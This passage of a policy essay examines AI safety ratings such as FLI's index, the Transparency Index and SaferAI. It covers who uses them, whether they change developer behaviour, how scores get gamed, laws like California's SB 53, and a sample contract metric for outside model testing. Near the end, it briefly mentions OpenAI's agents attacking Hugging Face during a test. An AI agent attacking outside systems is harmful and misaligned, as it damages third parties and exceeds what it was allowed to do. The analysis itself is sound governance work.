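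Shareholder proposals are also limited to companies with public shareholders. xAI came within reach only on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX, its new owner, listed on the stock market. In May a group of non-profits had warned prospective investors in a letter about xAI's safety record, WIRED reported. Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders. By then, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes, SpaceX had raised $75 billion. FLI's F for xAI appeared on 7 July, too late for anyone deciding whether to buy at the offering. (One signatory of the letter was Encode, whose president sits on FLI's panel, so the warning and the F aren't fully independent opinions.)

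### What the other users would need

Wan and colleagues write that the EU's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress both incorporated the 2023 Transparency Index. This is the index team's own account, but it is plausible because 100 precisely worded indicators are easy to adapt into a disclosure law. A regulator could also use scores to choose which company's framework to read first, but to fine that company it would need evidence of what happened inside the company.

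Buyers have more leverage than most, at least before they sign a contract. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the investor network PRI, report that a panel at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 called demand for responsible vendors a key driver of better governance. A hospital could ask a supplier about the indicators on which the supplier scored badly. It would still need tests of the model in its own setting, and a contract that specifies what happens if the supplier's answers turn out to be false. A public buyer usually also has to treat bidders equally. A minimum grade from a panel that keeps its members' marks confidential would be far harder to defend than a requirement that every bidder can read and meet, particularly if some bidders have no grade.

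Insurers need to know how likely a loss is and how large it would be, but nobody has linked any of these ratings to losses. An insurer could instead make one specific practice a condition of cover, as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

For an employee, the most useful part of a rating may be SaferAI's quotations of the company's public promises, because someone inside the company can see whether it keeps them. California's SB 53 protects employees who report safety violations at large developers, so the whistleblowing indicators now have some legal backing in that state.

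Journalists are the most visible users of the ratings. Axios led its story on FLI's July 2026 index with the weakened pause pledges and gave the grades further down, which was more informative than leading with the grades. Mistral hadn't filled in FLI's survey, but it sent Axios a statement defending open models.

### Does being rated change a company?

The standard study outside AI is Chatterji and Toffel's *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), which examined the environmental ratings of several hundred American companies that a prominent agency published for investors. The agency had expanded its coverage, so some companies were first rated for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Companies with a poor first rating later improved their environmental performance more than the others did, especially where improvement cost little or the company had more to gain from it. The study measured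 performance by pollution, which the companies had to report separately, so the results didn't depend on the raters' own assessments.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies suggesting that public assessments can influence technology companies. In 2017, researchers tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had narrowed these gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had gaps about as large as the original three had started with. Kogen (2022) studied a 2018 ranking of 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression, using the ranking's internal documents and interviews with people at 11 of the companies and 14 civil society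 groups. She concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

The Transparency Index allows a similar comparison. Its average score rose sharply in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues think the index contributed. If the 2023 scores had shamed companies into openness, companies scored that year should have been ahead of newcomers in 2024. But going by the published scores, the eight returning developers averaged about 58 points and the six newcomers about 57.5. A poor score in 2023 therefore seems to have mattered much less than being asked in 2024 to submit a report. The newcomers may have been unusually open to begin with, however, since five of the 19 companies the team contacted did not submit one.

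The effect also did not last at every company. Meta's score halved in 2025. Wan and colleagues point out that the five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the table that year. They suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

The main evidence of whether FLI's index influences companies is which of them answer its survey. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown little or no interest at first. But five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune, and five of nine for the next, so the number has stopped growing. xAI, which had answered before, stopped in 2026. Outsiders don't know why, but the prospect of a lower grade evidently didn't prevent it.

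### Who gets the credit

Companies rarely explain why they change a policy, and they usually face several pressures at once. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. During the same period, FLI was publishing grades every six months. The deadlines, the grades or a competitor's new framework could have caused the updates.

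WBA has the same difficulty. Its coalition started work two months before the release of ChatGPT, after which many companies would have written AI principles anyway. But some companies gave WBA better evidence by telling it privately that the investors had prompted or accelerated their decision.

A researcher could separate the effect of a rating from the effect of a law by comparing items that the law requires with items that only the rating rewards. For example, California requires a published framework, but FLI also gives credit for publishing a chatbot's system prompt. If rated companies began to publish their prompts and similar unrated companies didn't, the rating would be the more likely cause.

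### Improving the score without improving safety

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people try to score well on it. WBA's measure of whether companies publish AI principles is an example. Between September 2023 and September 2024, the number of companies with published principles rose from 52 to 71, but the share of those whose principles mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%. WBA calls principles a "safe" disclosure and says that details of how companies apply them remain elusive. A company could meet the investors' original request by publishing principles without showing how it applies them.

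The same report gives an example of a target that is harder to game. SAP, the German software company, puts every AI project through a mandatory ethics assessment and rejects those that fail. It has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. The number of rejected projects is harder to raise through publicity alone, though a company could still inflate it by assessing hopeless projects.

xAI's F in the safety ratings was so close to a D- that filling in FLI's questionnaire might have earned it a passing grade without any change to Grok. Scoring companies on whether they respond has some value, because the answers would have given the panel more information, but a customer who required a passing grade would have bought Grok with the same safeguards as before.

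Raters can respond by changing what they measure, as WBA did when it moved from assessing companies' principles to assessing how companies apply them. But old and new scores are then no longer comparable, as happened with the Transparency Index in 2025.

### When an indicator becomes a legal duty

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented California's SB 53 as a way to turn the leading developers' voluntary practices into law. According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary, the final bill requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Raters already looked for practices similar to all three. The bill also prohibits developers from lying about whether they are following their frameworks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

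California's SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how good a company's safety framework must be. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that a company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. California has to accept a do-nothing framework, though it can punish a company for breaking the framework it published. SaferAI can give a do-nothing framework a score near zero but has no power to punish breaches.

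SaferAI's ratings and SB 53 also give companies opposing incentives. SaferAI rewards firm wording, but under SB 53 the state could fine a company for breaking any "we will" promise, so a cautious lawyer would recommend "may" instead. The fine is probably too small to determine the wording, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is about one 75,000th of what SpaceX raised in its offering. But raters should watch for frameworks that become vaguer as enforcement gets closer.

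The incident reports won't help raters much either. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state then publishes an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, so raters won't learn which company had the incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the main differences from SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, makes them register, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and lets regulators write detailed rules. Regulators could use those rules to adopt a rater's indicator without waiting for a new law.

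Neither of those differences provides an outside check on what a company writes. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amending SB 53 to require an annual audit of whether developers follow their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the enacted law partly because it has no robust audit requirement. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Such audits could replace a lot of guesswork in the ratings if auditors are allowed to publish enough of what they find.

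Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FLI gives companies credit for signing the EU's code of practice, while the Commission can use its powers to ask whether they have done what the code describes.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond what these laws require by pledging to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations give some idea of the access involved. Embedded evaluators could confirm facts for raters that public documents can't establish, such as the date staff began using a model. But a pledge can be withdrawn, as the pause commitments were, and an evaluator who needs the company's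 permission to publish can't hold it to account in public. Raters should therefore score the terms of the arrangement, especially who controls publication, and give little credit for the announcement.

### Turning "has a good safety framework" into something enforceable

A large customer that wants to write a safety requirement into its contract with a developer has to choose one specific practice that a good safety framework should produce. Requiring "a good safety framework" would not work, because the two sides would argue about what "good" means. The customer could, for example, require outside testers to finish testing a model before the developer uses it broadly inside the company. FLI's evidence records that outside testers finished with Meta's model before broad internal use, but with OpenAI's only afterwards.

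| Part of the metric | What the contract could specify |
|---|---|
| Indicator | An outside evaluator finished testing the model for severe risks before more than a tenth of the developer's staff could use it |
| Required evidence | The evaluator's signed statement of the model version, the risks tested and the dates; the developer's access logs |
| Threshold | Every flagship model released in the period; one late test is a fail, and missing records count as "not shown" |
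| Date | Models released from 1 January to 30 June 2027; evidence due by 31 July |
| Verifier | An auditor chosen and paid by the customer, with access to the logs |
| Right of reply | 14 days to correct the draft finding with documents; the reply appears beside the result |
| Consequence | After a fail or "not shown", the customer may stay on the older model at the same price; after a second, it may leave without penalty |

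The dates, percentages and penalties are illustrations, but each row specifies something that the ratings leave open. "Not shown" distinguishes a company that hides its records from one that tested late, while ensuring that hiding them brings no advantage. The right of reply is limited to documents because a promise to do better next time doesn't change what happened. The consequence is mild enough that the customer might use it, which is less likely if the only remedy is to cancel the whole contract.

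If a contract instead required only a C+ from FLI, OpenAI would have breached it in July 2026 by 0.02 points. OpenAI couldn't have worked out which practice to change, and the customer couldn't have proved that the grade was right. FLI could also unintentionally change what the contract required by adding an indicator or replacing a panel member. Anthropic would have complied throughout, because it had a C+ both before and after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. An indicator for that promise, written into the contract, would have shown the change in February.

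A developer could get around the testing metric by hiring an undemanding evaluator, or by giving a model to just under a tenth of its staff. The metric also wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, since they did so during a test. A customer would want several such metrics, including one on how safely the developer runs its tests, and should revise them when companies learn to meet them without serving their purpose. The overall grade is more useful earlier, when the customer is deciding which suppliers to question most closely.

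Few customers are big enough to demand OpenAI's access logs. A small customer can do a weaker check with public documents, by seeing whether the evaluator's report is dated before the model's release. Or it can join other customers in asking for the logs, much as WBA's investors made requests as a group.
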